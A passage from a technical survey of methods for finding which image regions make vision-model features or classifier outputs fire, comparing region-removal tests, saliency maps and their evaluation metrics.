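$\mathrm{TV}$ is large for jagged masks, and $\mathrm{AV}$ is the mask's average value, so the first two terms favour smooth, small regions. The other terms reward a high class probability when only the region remains and a low one when the region is missing. The weights $\lambda$ balance the terms. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate network to produce such masks directly, at more than 100 images per second. During training they switched at random between blur and noisy colour as the fill, so that the network couldn't adapt its masks to either.

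To check a finished mask, they cropped the photograph to the tightest box around it, enlarged the crop to full size and ran the classifier again. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the class probability on the crop is $p$, the score is

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p,$$

and lower is better. A box covering a quarter of the image with $p = 0.8$ scores −1.16, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. On ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet, their masks averaged 0.318. Boxes that people had drawn around the objects averaged 0.284, boxes from gradient maps 0.451, and the uncropped image 1.366.

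Cropping needs no fill, which removes one source of doubt, but it magnifies the contents and moves them to new positions. A feature that responds to small windows may switch off because the windows are now large, and the token a researcher was reading no longer covers the same part of the scene.

### Refining the parts that matter

ReX, the tool by Chockler and colleagues, works with combinations of regions, so it can keep two distant parts without keeping everything between them.

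1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Show every combination of the four, with the rest filled, and record which combinations keep the original label. This takes 14 runs, since the result for the full image is already known.
3. Score each rectangle by its responsibility for the label.
4. Take the smallest combination that kept the label and cut its rectangles into four again. If the combination contains two rectangles, hold one of them in view while refining the other, then swap.
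5. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same score.
6. Repeat with 20 random starting cuts and average the scores, which gives a ranking of all the pixels.
7. Starting from a fully filled image, uncover pixels in that order until the label returns.

With the two corner patches, a search that cut the image through the middle would find that the top left and bottom right rectangles together keep the feature on, and would then shrink each one separately. The search repeats with different random cuts because an attempt can end at the first cut. This happens if the evidence lies in the exact centre and the cut divides it among all four rectangles, so that they all score the same.

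The paper describes the responsibility score in two conflicting ways, so anyone who implements it has to choose one. In the worked example, two rectangles that keep the label only when both are visible get 1/2 each, which matches the definition by size of the sufficient set. The pseudocode instead counts the number $k$ of other rectangles that must be covered before covering this one changes the label, and gives this one a score of $1/(k+1)$. Two rectangles that are both necessary would then get 1 each, and two interchangeable ones would get 1/2 each, the reverse of what the definition gives.

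On ImageNet photographs, the regions ReX found for ResNet50 covered 3.3 percent of the image on average, about the area of a 41 by 41 pixel square. The average was 2.9 percent for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, but 16.9 percent for a vision transformer. Chockler and colleagues also applied the last step to pixel rankings from other tools. With LIME's rankings, the regions covered 6.5 percent of the image for ResNet50 and 22.5 percent for the transformer. ReX took about six seconds per image on one graphics processor.

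The last step tests the final region, so it is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal. A pixel near the top of the ranking stays in the region even if later pixels make it redundant, so it makes sense to follow the search with a pass that tries to remove pixels.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging, a method from programming, does such a pass systematically. It shrinks a long input that crashes a program to a short one that still crashes it. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to vision models, preserving the predicted class instead of the crash.

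The procedure divides the current set of units into two groups and tries removing each. If the prediction holds without a group, the procedure discards that group permanently and starts again on the remaining units. If it can't discard either group, it divides the set into twice as many groups, and so on down to single units. Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are needed for the prediction.

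| Units left | Groups tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | the second group can go |
| 1 to 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | neither can go, so divide further |
| 1 to 4 | {1} | unit 1 can go |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2, 3}, {4} | neither can go, so divide further |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2}, {3} | unit 3 can go |
| 2, 4 | {2}, {4} | neither can go, so stop |

This takes 11 runs. Trying the units one at a time would have taken eight, so delta debugging has no advantage on a set this small. It helps with larger sets, where one successful test can discard 98 of 196 patches. For $M$ units, the number of runs grows roughly as $M \log M$ in good cases and as $M^2$ in the worst case.

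Delta debugging returns a 1-minimal set, meaning that removing any single unit from it changes the prediction. This holds even without monotonicity, because the procedure stops only after it has tried removing each unit of the final set on its own. A smaller sufficient set may still exist, as with any check that removes one patch at a time. For the two corner patches, delta debugging on a 14 by 14 grid would return the eight grid squares that the patches touch, or 4 percent of the image, whereas box trimming returned the whole image.

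Khadka and colleagues use a faster version for networks such as ResNet50, whose last feature maps each add separately to the class scores. It tests each unit only once. They state that this gives the same guarantee, but that is true only if no unit counts against the predicted class. Suppose three units contribute +2, +1 and −2.5 to the class's lead over its closest rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Removing the first or second unit would lose the lead, so both stay. Removing the third raises the lead to 3, which makes the second unit unnecessary, but the procedure doesn't test it again.

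In convolutional networks, DD-CAM sets whole feature maps in the last stage to zero, and in transformers it zeroes patch tokens just before the last block. It doesn't remove parts of the image itself. The tokens have exchanged information by then, so DD-CAM may select a token that covers the floor because it carries information about a dog elsewhere in the picture. To find the cause in the picture, the researcher has to run the same procedure on patches of the input image.

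### Growing a region

A search can also start with nothing and add regions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, present EAGLE, which looks for the parts of an image that lead a vision-language model to produce particular words. They divide the image into small irregular regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and score a set of regions $S$ by

$$F(S) = p_{\text{keep}}(S) + 1 - p_{\text{remove}}(S),$$

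where $p$ is the probability of the chosen word when the model sees only $S$ or everything except $S$. For several words they add up the scores. At each step the search adds the region that raises $F$ most.

The AND and OR features show why it helps to use both terms. At the first step, only the removal term differs between region A and an irrelevant region for the AND feature, and only the keep term does for the OR feature.

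Chen and colleagues tested each term separately on image captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured the average word probability while adding regions to an empty image in the order found (insertion, where higher is better) and while removing them from the full image (deletion, where lower is better).

| Score used in the search | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep term only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
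| Removal term only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

As expected, each term does well on the measure it resembles. The useful result is that the joint score does no worse on either measure.

Ranking all $N$ regions requires $\tfrac{1}{2}N^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}N$ evaluations of the score, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each evaluation compares two altered images, so a straightforward program would run the model about 4,160 times. Chen and colleagues list this amount of computation as a limitation. Using 36 regions instead of 64 lowered the insertion score only from 0.701 to 0.687, so a coarse division may be good enough for a first look.

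Even the joint score can miss a cause if the search adds regions one at a time. For example, a latent might fire only when a picture contains at least one heap of pills and one frowning face. If the picture has two of each, keeping only one of these four regions leaves the latent off, and removing only one leaves it on. Each region therefore seems as irrelevant as the background. To find the cause, the search would have to try a heap and a face together.

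*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* describes VX-CODE, a search that tests several patches together. With 256 patches, the first step alone could involve 32,640 pairs. To save time, the method first ranks patches by their individual effect and forms combinations only among the best 30, which reduces the first step to 256 single tests and 435 pairs. It also stops combining after the first tenth of the patches. The paper found that these shortcuts reduced accuracy only slightly. In the picture with the pills, however, no relevant patch has an individual effect, so the method could discard all of them before testing any combinations.

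### Optimising a soft mask

The searches above try one set of regions after another. When the feature is a differentiable function of the image, a researcher can adjust all the pixels of a mask at the same time by following the gradient. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, do this in a method called SEAMS. Each pixel gets a mask value between 0 and 1, and a budget $\alpha$ limits how much of the image can stay visible. The method minimises

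$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(\tilde x) - g(x)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\alpha.$$

$g$ is any differentiable output of the model, and $\tilde x$ is the masked image. The first term is the average squared difference between the output on masked images and on the original. The second term penalizes a large budget. Because all pixels share the budget, raising the mask in one place lowers it elsewhere, and most values end up near 0 or 1.

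The search fills the masked pixels with a mix of a strongly blurred copy of the image and a distorted copy, using new random distortions at each step. It also randomly crops, rotates, flips and changes the colours of the masked image before passing it to the model. These variations make the mask less likely to depend on one particular fill.

This is the only one of these methods whose paper reports tests on internal representations. On ten photographs with a small vision transformer, the average budget was 1.7 percent when the target was the probability of a class, 8.6 percent for the vector of the class token, and 6.3 percent for the full grid of patch tokens. The masked images preserved the patch tokens less faithfully than the class token, with average cosine similarities to the original vectors of 0.69 and 0.92. Preserving one number presumably takes less of the image than preserving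 hundreds, so a single latent may need a region closer in size to the one for a class probability.

In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS keeps one or a few strawberries and drops the rest, which aren't needed to preserve the output. The choice is fairly stable across random seeds. With five seeds, the masks for the small transformer overlapped by 56 to 62 percent on average, measured as shared area divided by combined area. But masks for the transformer and for ConvNeXt overlapped by only 12 to 13 percent, although they preserved the outputs about equally well. A region that is sufficient for one model is therefore a poor guide to which part of the image another model relies on.

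A run of 2,000 steps took about 40 seconds per image. Shorter runs can be better for finding a region of fixed size. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pixels and filled the rest with ROAD's weighted averages, a 50-step run preserved a class probability of 79.6 percent, while a 500-step run preserved 73.1 percent. The longer run had concentrated on so few pixels that it hardly ranked the others.

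A soft mask still needs a separate keep test. Pixels with intermediate mask values remain partly visible, and the method checks whether the kept pixels are sufficient only with its own mixture of fills. For the keep test, the researcher rounds the mask values to 0 or 1, replaces the removed pixels with an ordinary fill and runs the model again.

### Boxes or free-form masks

Free-form masks can fit evidence of any shape, but they also give a search more ways to fool the model. A 14 by 14 grid has about $10^{59}$ possible sets of patches, compared with 11,025 boxes. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat, yet stops the classifier from recognising it. A plain box could not produce that pattern. It is also easier to find a control region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture for a box than for a scattered mask, which leaves holes of many shapes.

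However, a box also includes everything between the pieces of evidence. If the region that delta debugging returns fills most of its bounding box, the box is a fair summary. In the example with two corner patches, the region fills only 4 percent of the box. A short list of boxes, one around each connected piece, describes such a result much better. The researcher can run the keep test on all the boxes together to check that replacing the pieces with rectangles hasn't changed the result.

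### Finding several sufficient regions

Most searches stop at the first region that passes, but the search in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) continues until no sufficient region is left. Its inner loop divides the visible part of the image into 16 groups of pixels and drops the group whose removal changes the class score least. It then divides the remainder into 16 smaller groups and repeats the removal, stopping when the next one would change the label. The outer loop covers the region that the inner loop found and starts again on the rest of the image.

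For one photograph of a cat, ResNet-101 had six separate sufficient regions, including the right eye with the stripes on the face, the left ear, and the stripes on the body. With all six covered, the network labelled the picture as a kind of butterfly. Across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, predictions with only one sufficient region were right 53.8 percent of the time, while those with ten or more were right 93.7 percent of the time. Images with several sufficient regions often seem to be clear, typical examples of their class, so redundancy should be common in the pictures that researchers tend to pick for testing a feature.

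Covering each region before looking for the next makes the regions disjoint, so the search misses any sufficient region that overlaps one it has already found. Suppose a feature needs any two of three patches. Each of the three pairs is a minimal sufficient region, but any two pairs share a patch, so the search finds only one.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into 49 squares and looked for minimal sets of squares, which could overlap, that preserved at least 90 percent of the classifier's confidence. There are more than eight billion ways to choose ten squares out of 49, so they used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising sets at each step and discards the others. At the widest setting, the search extended each of 15 sets in 15 ways, each time adding one square suggested by a heatmap, and kept the best 15 of the resulting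 225 sets.

On VGGNet, an older convolutional network, the search found a sufficient set of ten squares or fewer, at most a fifth of the image, for about 80 percent of the ImageNet validation images. Adding squares in the order ranked by two common heatmaps found one that small for only about half of the images.

The paper is less clear about how many sufficient regions an image has. In one table, the widest search finds an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, most often two. In another, 79 percent of images have only one. These figures can't both describe the same search, so the study is better evidence that an image can have more than one sufficient region than it is for any particular count.

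Shitole and colleagues display the result as a structured attention graph. Each sufficient region is at the top, with versions missing one square below it, along with the network's remaining confidence. The researchers showed people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which one the network would score higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that their accuracy rose from 57 to 86 percent when they saw the graph. Ordinary heatmaps didn't help significantly, possibly because they drew attention to a single explanation.

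### Starting from objects

A researcher can avoid much of the search by testing whole objects, using labelled boxes from an object detector or outlines from a segmentation model such as Segment Anything. With 30 candidates, running both region tests on each takes 60 runs, and keep tests on all 435 pairs are still practical. The researcher can then start trimming from the best candidate's box to find out whether the feature needs the whole dog or just its snout. Zhou and colleagues used an early version of this approach when they reduced bedroom scenes using hand-drawn outlines.

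The candidates limit what the search can find, since shadows, textures and the arrangement of several objects may have no box of their own. Chockler and colleagues point to a study of brain scans in which LIME performed poorly because the segments it started from had no medical meaning, while ReX avoided this problem by using random rectangles.

A language model that can interpret images could also choose the candidates. It would name a likely cause, use a detector to find the matching box, run the tests and use the activations to decide what to try next. In a cluttered room, this could quickly move the search from "floor" to "pills". However, the model would favour causes that are easy to name, and its explanation could be fluent without matching the measured activation. The log should therefore include every box the model tried as well as the one it reported.

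### Using these searches on an internal feature

Apart from SEAMS, these methods were designed for a model's final output. The table lists the main change that each one needs.

| Search | Original target | Change for an internal feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReX, by Chockler and colleagues | class label | replace "same label" with "activation at least $t$" |
| DD-CAM, by Khadka and colleagues | class label | use the threshold, and remove image patches instead of late tokens |
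| EAGLE, by Chen and colleagues | generated words | replace the word's probability with the share of activation retained |
| Minimal Sufficient Views, by Kawano and colleagues | class label | use the threshold, and remove the group that leaves the activation highest |
| Structured attention graphs, by Shitole and colleagues | class probability | require a share of the original activation |
| SEAMS, by Trędowicz and colleagues | any differentiable output | read the feature at the chosen token, and leave out crops, rotations and flips |

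The change to Minimal Sufficient Views fixes a small flaw in when the search stops. The original rule removes the group that changes the score least, and stops if that removal fails. But removing a different group, one that suppressed the feature, might have raised the activation and kept the feature on. The changed rule always tries the removal that leaves the activation highest, so if that removal fails, every other removal at that step would fail too.

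SEAMS needs a different change because its random crops and flips move the picture but not the token grid. After a flip, the token that covered the floor may cover a window. This matters little for a class probability, but it makes the activation at one fixed token meaningless.

A higher threshold can require a larger region. Suppose four patches contribute 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to a latent's activation of 6. With a threshold at half the original activation, the first patch is sufficient. At 90 percent, the level Shitole and colleagues used for class confidence, the smallest sufficient region has three patches. A researcher who compares box sizes between features should set the threshold at the same percentage of the original activation for each feature.

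A keep search also has to account for the patch under the reading point. For the "Despair" latent, the reading token lies on the floor. If the search keeps only a box around the pills and the frowning face, the floor patch turns grey, and that alone may switch the latent off. The search would then stretch the box to include the floor. Khadka and colleagues always keep the class token while they remove others, and the same idea works here. The researcher can first check that the feature is off when only the reading patch is visible, then keep that patch visible in every trial and search the rest of the image. The resulting region is sufficient together with the reading patch, and the researcher should report that condition.

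The search selected this region, possibly from thousands of candidates, because it passed the keep test, so repeating the test with the same fill adds no information. It is better to test the region with a fill that the search never used, or to paste it into several other photographs in which the feature is off.

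## How do region tests disagree with saliency maps and activation maps?

Saliency maps and region tests can disagree about what made a feature fire, because most saliency methods never run the model on an image with the region removed.

### How saliency methods assign scores

The gradient method scores each pixel $x_i$ by $\partial z/\partial x_i$, the gradient of the activation $z$.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $\bar x$, often a black one, and gradually fades in the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

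$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $z(x) - z(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. The baseline plays the same role as a fill, so the choice of baseline affects the map.

Grad-CAM works on the activations of a chosen layer. It averages the gradient for each channel over all $P$ positions, uses the result as that channel's weight, and adds up the weighted channels at each position $p$:

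$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{k,p}}, \qquad \text{map}_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,p}\Big).$$

$A_{k,p}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$. Grad-CAM then stretches this coarse grid to the size of the image. In a vision transformer, the positions are tokens. So for the invented latent that fires over the floor because of a dog, Grad-CAM at the latent's own layer would highlight the floor, as an activation map would.

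Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the activation and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the inputs that contributed to it. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) describes LRP as using fixed rules designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, also passes shares along the attention connections, so it can trace an activation from a floor token to an object elsewhere in the image.

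### Why a score need not predict a removal

The AND and OR features show what Integrated Gradients can miss. Let $a$ and $b$, the visibility of regions A and B, now take any value from 0 to 1. A smooth AND feature is $2ab$, and a smooth OR feature is $2(a + b - ab)$. Both equal 2 on the full image and 0 on the fill.

| Measurement for region A | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the full image | 2 | 0 |
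| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in activation when A is removed | 2 | 0 |
| Activation when only A is kept | 0 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients gives A the same score for both features, although A is necessary for one and sufficient for the other. In these examples, the score is the average of the last two rows. A bright patch on an Integrated Gradients map could therefore pass only the removal test or only the keep test.

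The gradient matches the removal result here only because each feature changes linearly as A fades. Suppose instead that $z = \min(2, 4a)$. The activation stays at 2 until half of A's visibility is gone, so the gradient on the full image is zero, even though removing A reduces the activation to 0. Integrated Gradients gets this case right because it also samples the steep part of the curve.

A large gradient can be just as misleading. If $z = 2 + 0.1\sin(50a)$, the gradient at $a = 1$ is about 4.8, which suggests that A matters a great deal. But removing all of A raises the activation by only 0.03.

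LRP in its basic form doesn't use gradients of this kind, but it still divides up the activation computed on the intact image. If either of two dogs is enough to produce the activation, LRP may assign large shares to both, even though removing just one would not change the activation.

### Tracing CLIP's latents back to the picture

Han and colleagues compared saliency maps with activation maps for SAE latents in CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. They call their method Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). For each layer, they trained a separate Matryoshka SAE on 500 million ImageNet patches. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group must rebuild the model's vector using only its own latents.

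CaFE explains an activation by tracing it back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer and giving each input patch a score. Han and colleagues tried AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by covering many combinations of patches. As a baseline, they ranked patches by the latent's own activation at each position.

They used the insertion test to compare the rankings, adding patches to a blank image in ranked order and measuring the area under the activation curve. The area is larger when the activation returns sooner. AttnLRP gave the best results, and its rankings beat the activation rankings across the layers. The gain was modest but still present for latents that fired at the same place as their cause.

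CaFE's maps are attributions, despite the word "causal" in its name. Only the insertion test changes the image and measures the latent again. Kim and colleagues, who include all three original authors, use more cautious language in the follow-up. They rename the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, describe the evidence as "attributional" instead of "causal", and call the insertion test a proxy for sufficiency.

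This distinction matters for the claim that the "Despair" latent needs both the pills and the frowning face. The insertion test supports the method on average, but the paper describes no runs that cover the pills and the face separately. Four runs would test the claim directly: one with both visible, one with only the face covered, one with only the pills covered and one with both covered. The floor patch where the latent peaks should stay visible in all four.

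Han and colleagues say on a poster about the study that they left out the deletion test because every method got the same score. Removing the patch at the selected position immediately reduced the latent to zero. This complicates the claim that activation peaks are merely correlated with the cause, because with a blank fill, the patch under the peak was necessary for the activation there. That patch may supply real evidence, or blanking it may disturb its token so much that information from elsewhere no longer activates the latent. Replacing the floor patch with a different piece of floor would help to distinguish these explanations.

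Han and colleagues got the figure of about 14 percent for mismatched latents by inspecting the first 100 latents in layer 22 by hand. They counted a latent as mismatched if the patches where it fired most strongly didn't match the evidence on its CaFE map, and they acknowledge that this labelling is subjective.

The 14 percent figure also counts disagreements between two kinds of map, and no region test was used to check which map was right. For a random sample of 100 latents, its 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 9 to 22 percent. But the first latents in a Matryoshka SAE usually belong to its smallest group, which has to capture the most general information with the fewest latents. If these SAEs follow that order, the share among all latents could be quite different.

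The maps can still suggest what an obscure latent represents. Kim and colleagues give the label "Three" to a layer 22 latent whose strongest patches seem to have little in common. Its maps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The maps alone can't show whether the latent responds to three things or to small groups in general. Covering one of the dogs would test the label, because a latent that depends on there being three things should then weaken or switch off.

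CaFE is also useful for latents that fire only at the class token, because their activation maps are blank. For a latent labelled "Green Image", CaFE highlights green areas throughout the scene.

### A map that fits and a response that doesn't

Retraining the same model with and without a region test in its training objective shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, did this with EA-CBM, a concept bottleneck model. Its score for concept $c$ is the average of an evidence map over the $P$ positions in the image:

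$$e_c(p) = \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{F}(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p e_c(p).$$

$\mathbf{F}(p)$ is the model's vector at position $p$, and $\mathbf{w}_c$ and $b_c$ are learned. With this design, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of the evidence map without the constant $b_c$, so it accurately shows how the last layer computes the score. But the vectors come from the final block of CLIP ViT-L/14, where the information at one position may have come from another.

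Yan and colleagues used images in which people had marked the part that each concept names, such as a lamp's shade. They trained the model on the concepts and classes, and added three objectives based on the marked regions. The first matches the features inside a region to the right concept. The second encourages positive evidence inside the region and discourages it outside. The third rewards the model when removing the named part from the image lowers the concept score more than removing a control region does.

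They measured localisation by drawing a 90 by 90 pixel window around the peak of each Grad-CAM map. A map counted as a hit if its window touched the marked region. This criterion is generous because the window covers 16 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

Dropping the third objective hardly affected localisation. The hit rate changed by at most 1.1 points on any of the six datasets, and it rose on one. On PACO-LVIS, a collection of objects with labelled parts, it fell from 83.6 to 82.9 percent.

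The removal tests gave a very different result. When the named part was removed, the average drop in the concept score on each of the six datasets ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations with the third objective, and from 0.10 to 0.84 without it. Control removals lowered the score by at most 0.21 on average, with or without the objective. The objective made the drop from removing the named part 1.3 to 9.5 times as large, depending on the dataset.

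The results for other combinations of objectives are even clearer. The table compares PACO-LVIS with CUB, a collection of bird photographs. "Removal" is the percentage of cases where removing the named part lowered the score more than the average control did.

| Region objectives used in training | PACO-LVIS: Grad-CAM hit | PACO-LVIS: removal | CUB: Grad-CAM hit | CUB: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
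| None | 39.9 | 57.1 | 17.8 | 66.3 |
| First and second | 82.9 | 61.3 | 98.2 | 66.6 |
| Third only | 44.4 | 77.2 | 23.5 | 95.2 |
| All three | 83.6 | 78.2 | 98.4 | 96.1 |

On CUB, training on the location of the evidence raised the hit rate by 80 points but barely changed the removal result. Training on removals did nearly the reverse. The Grad-CAM peak for a concept score can therefore be in the right place when the score depends little on that place, or elsewhere when the score does depend on it.

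The comparison between these models is fairly well controlled. Each tested region had up to two controls, which were copies of its mask shifted to other places on the same object, with at least 95 percent of the original mask's area. The test filled the hole with a mean colour, whereas training used a mixture of blur, column averages and noise, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise the training fill, although both fills had soft edges. Each combination had only one training run. Because Yan and colleagues trained some models specifically to respond to removals, the table shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do in ordinary models.

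### Causal tokens and object boxes

*Where To Look?* approaches the question from inside the network. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing, which restores part of a model's internal state after damaging its input. They first ran CLIP on an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and recorded how well the two matched. They then added noise to the image, which changed the match score, and restored one token at one layer to its value from the clean run. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that returns:

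$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For each token, Kumar S and colleagues compared $\Gamma$ with the overlap between the token's image patch and a box around the object that the phrase describes. Across 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the type of damage. They conclude that tokens with a strong effect often lie outside the object.

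Their measure of overlap weakens this conclusion. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by their combined area, so a patch entirely inside a large box still gets a low value. For example, one token had a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049. A patch entirely inside a box about 20 times its size would get the same overlap, so this token may well have been on the object. Dividing by the patch's own area instead would remove the effect of box size. Other influential tokens had no overlap with the box, which this flaw can't explain.

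Even a better measure of overlap would not show which pixels matter. A token over the background can have a large effect because it carries information about the object, as the floor token does in the dog example. Restoring that token shows that its contents affect the match score. Covering the background in the picture would test whether the pixels there matter. The study also restores one token at a time, so it could miss an object whose evidence is spread across many tokens. Because it measures the match between image and text, it doesn't show what causes any particular internal feature to fire.

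### What insertion and deletion curves reward

Researchers often use insertion and deletion curves to decide which saliency map is most accurate. Each point on an insertion curve is a keep test on the patches added so far, and each point on a deletion curve is a removal test. The curves therefore depend on the fill, just as region tests do.

This dependence can favour some maps over others, even for a linear model $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose two pixels have weights of 1 and 3 and values of 0.9 and 0.1. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by 0.9, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.3, so the best deletion order starts with the first pixel, as does the order given by multiplying the gradient by the input. If the fill instead darkens each pixel by 0.1, the drops are 0.1 and 0.3, and the best order starts with the second pixel, as does the order given by the plain gradient.

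*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for linear models. When the fill is zero, the methods with the best deletion scores are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the results of many random masks. When the fill adds uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A method scores well when it estimates the effect of the same change that the test makes. If a map is built by setting patches to black and then tested with black patches, a high score partly reflects that match.

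The problem also appears in real networks. Picard and colleagues evaluated more than 15 saliency methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the choice of fill affected which methods scored best on deletion. The insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 fills. But insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were, for the network, very unlike normal photographs. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image look natural again. The steady rankings may therefore reflect a shared bias.

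Most of the fills also failed a basic check, because the network confidently predicted a class when the whole image was fill. Picard and colleagues instead generated images that bring activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. These images may still activate a latent in an earlier layer.

This bias probably doesn't explain AttnLRP's lead in the CaFE experiment. The insertion test started from a blank image, which could have helped Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP if they used that image as their baseline, but AttnLRP needs no baseline and did better than both. Its advantage over activation rankings could still depend on the fill, so the test is worth repeating with blur or a mean colour.

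Insertion curves can also rise above the activation on the full image. Kim and colleagues saw this when they inserted concepts, rather than patches, into the internal layers of ResNet50. Adding only the concepts with positive scores sometimes activated the target more strongly than adding every concept, because some concepts suppressed it. A saliency map that discards negative scores, as Grad-CAM does, would hide this suppression.

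### Sanity checks and their critics

Doubts about saliency maps long predate SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so a map that explains what a normal network has learned should look different for it.

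Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Randomizing the model's weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model. A person could easily mistake such a map for a good explanation because it outlines the object neatly.

Adebayo and colleagues got different results for Integrated Gradients depending on how they compared the maps. After they randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference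 from the baseline, so the image itself shapes the map.

Later work questioned how much a failed check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. On tasks designed to control for this, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested with unmodified gradients was sensitive to random weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and notes that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs.

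These replies weaken the case against particular methods, but passing a check still isn't evidence that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region. EA-CBM's maps, for example, come directly from its learned weights.

Small changes to an image can also alter a map while leaving the output nearly the same. Kim and colleagues repeated a known attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 to make one picture's map resemble the other's. Their own method, which divides each internal vector among the vectors that produced it, resisted the attack better than the five others they tested. In one example, the other methods' maps no longer highlighted the goldfish after the attack. Only a region test on both versions of the picture would show whether the network's output had also come to depend on different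 parts of the image.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which KernelSHAP approximates, have both properties.

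The basic problem appears in models with a single input, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the change in output from the baseline, so the score is 1 for both models. But a small increase in the actual input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

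The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes near the original input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate when the second is true. Answering by coin toss gives 0.5 for each and reaches the same limit.

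This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether the scores predicted how changing single pixels would affect the output. Every method they tried, including gradients, performed close to chance. On simpler tabular data, gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better.

The theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, so it doesn't directly settle whether Integrated Gradients can predict a removal test that uses its own baseline as the fill. In the one-input example, the score exactly equals the effect of moving to the baseline. With several regions, only the sum of their scores is guaranteed to equal the effect of removing them all together, and the AND and OR features show how the individual scores can mislead. The theorem is more relevant when the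 fill lies between the photograph and the baseline, such as a grey fill for a bright patch when the map's baseline is black.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a change, if the change is small enough. Removing a whole object is far too large a change for this result to apply.

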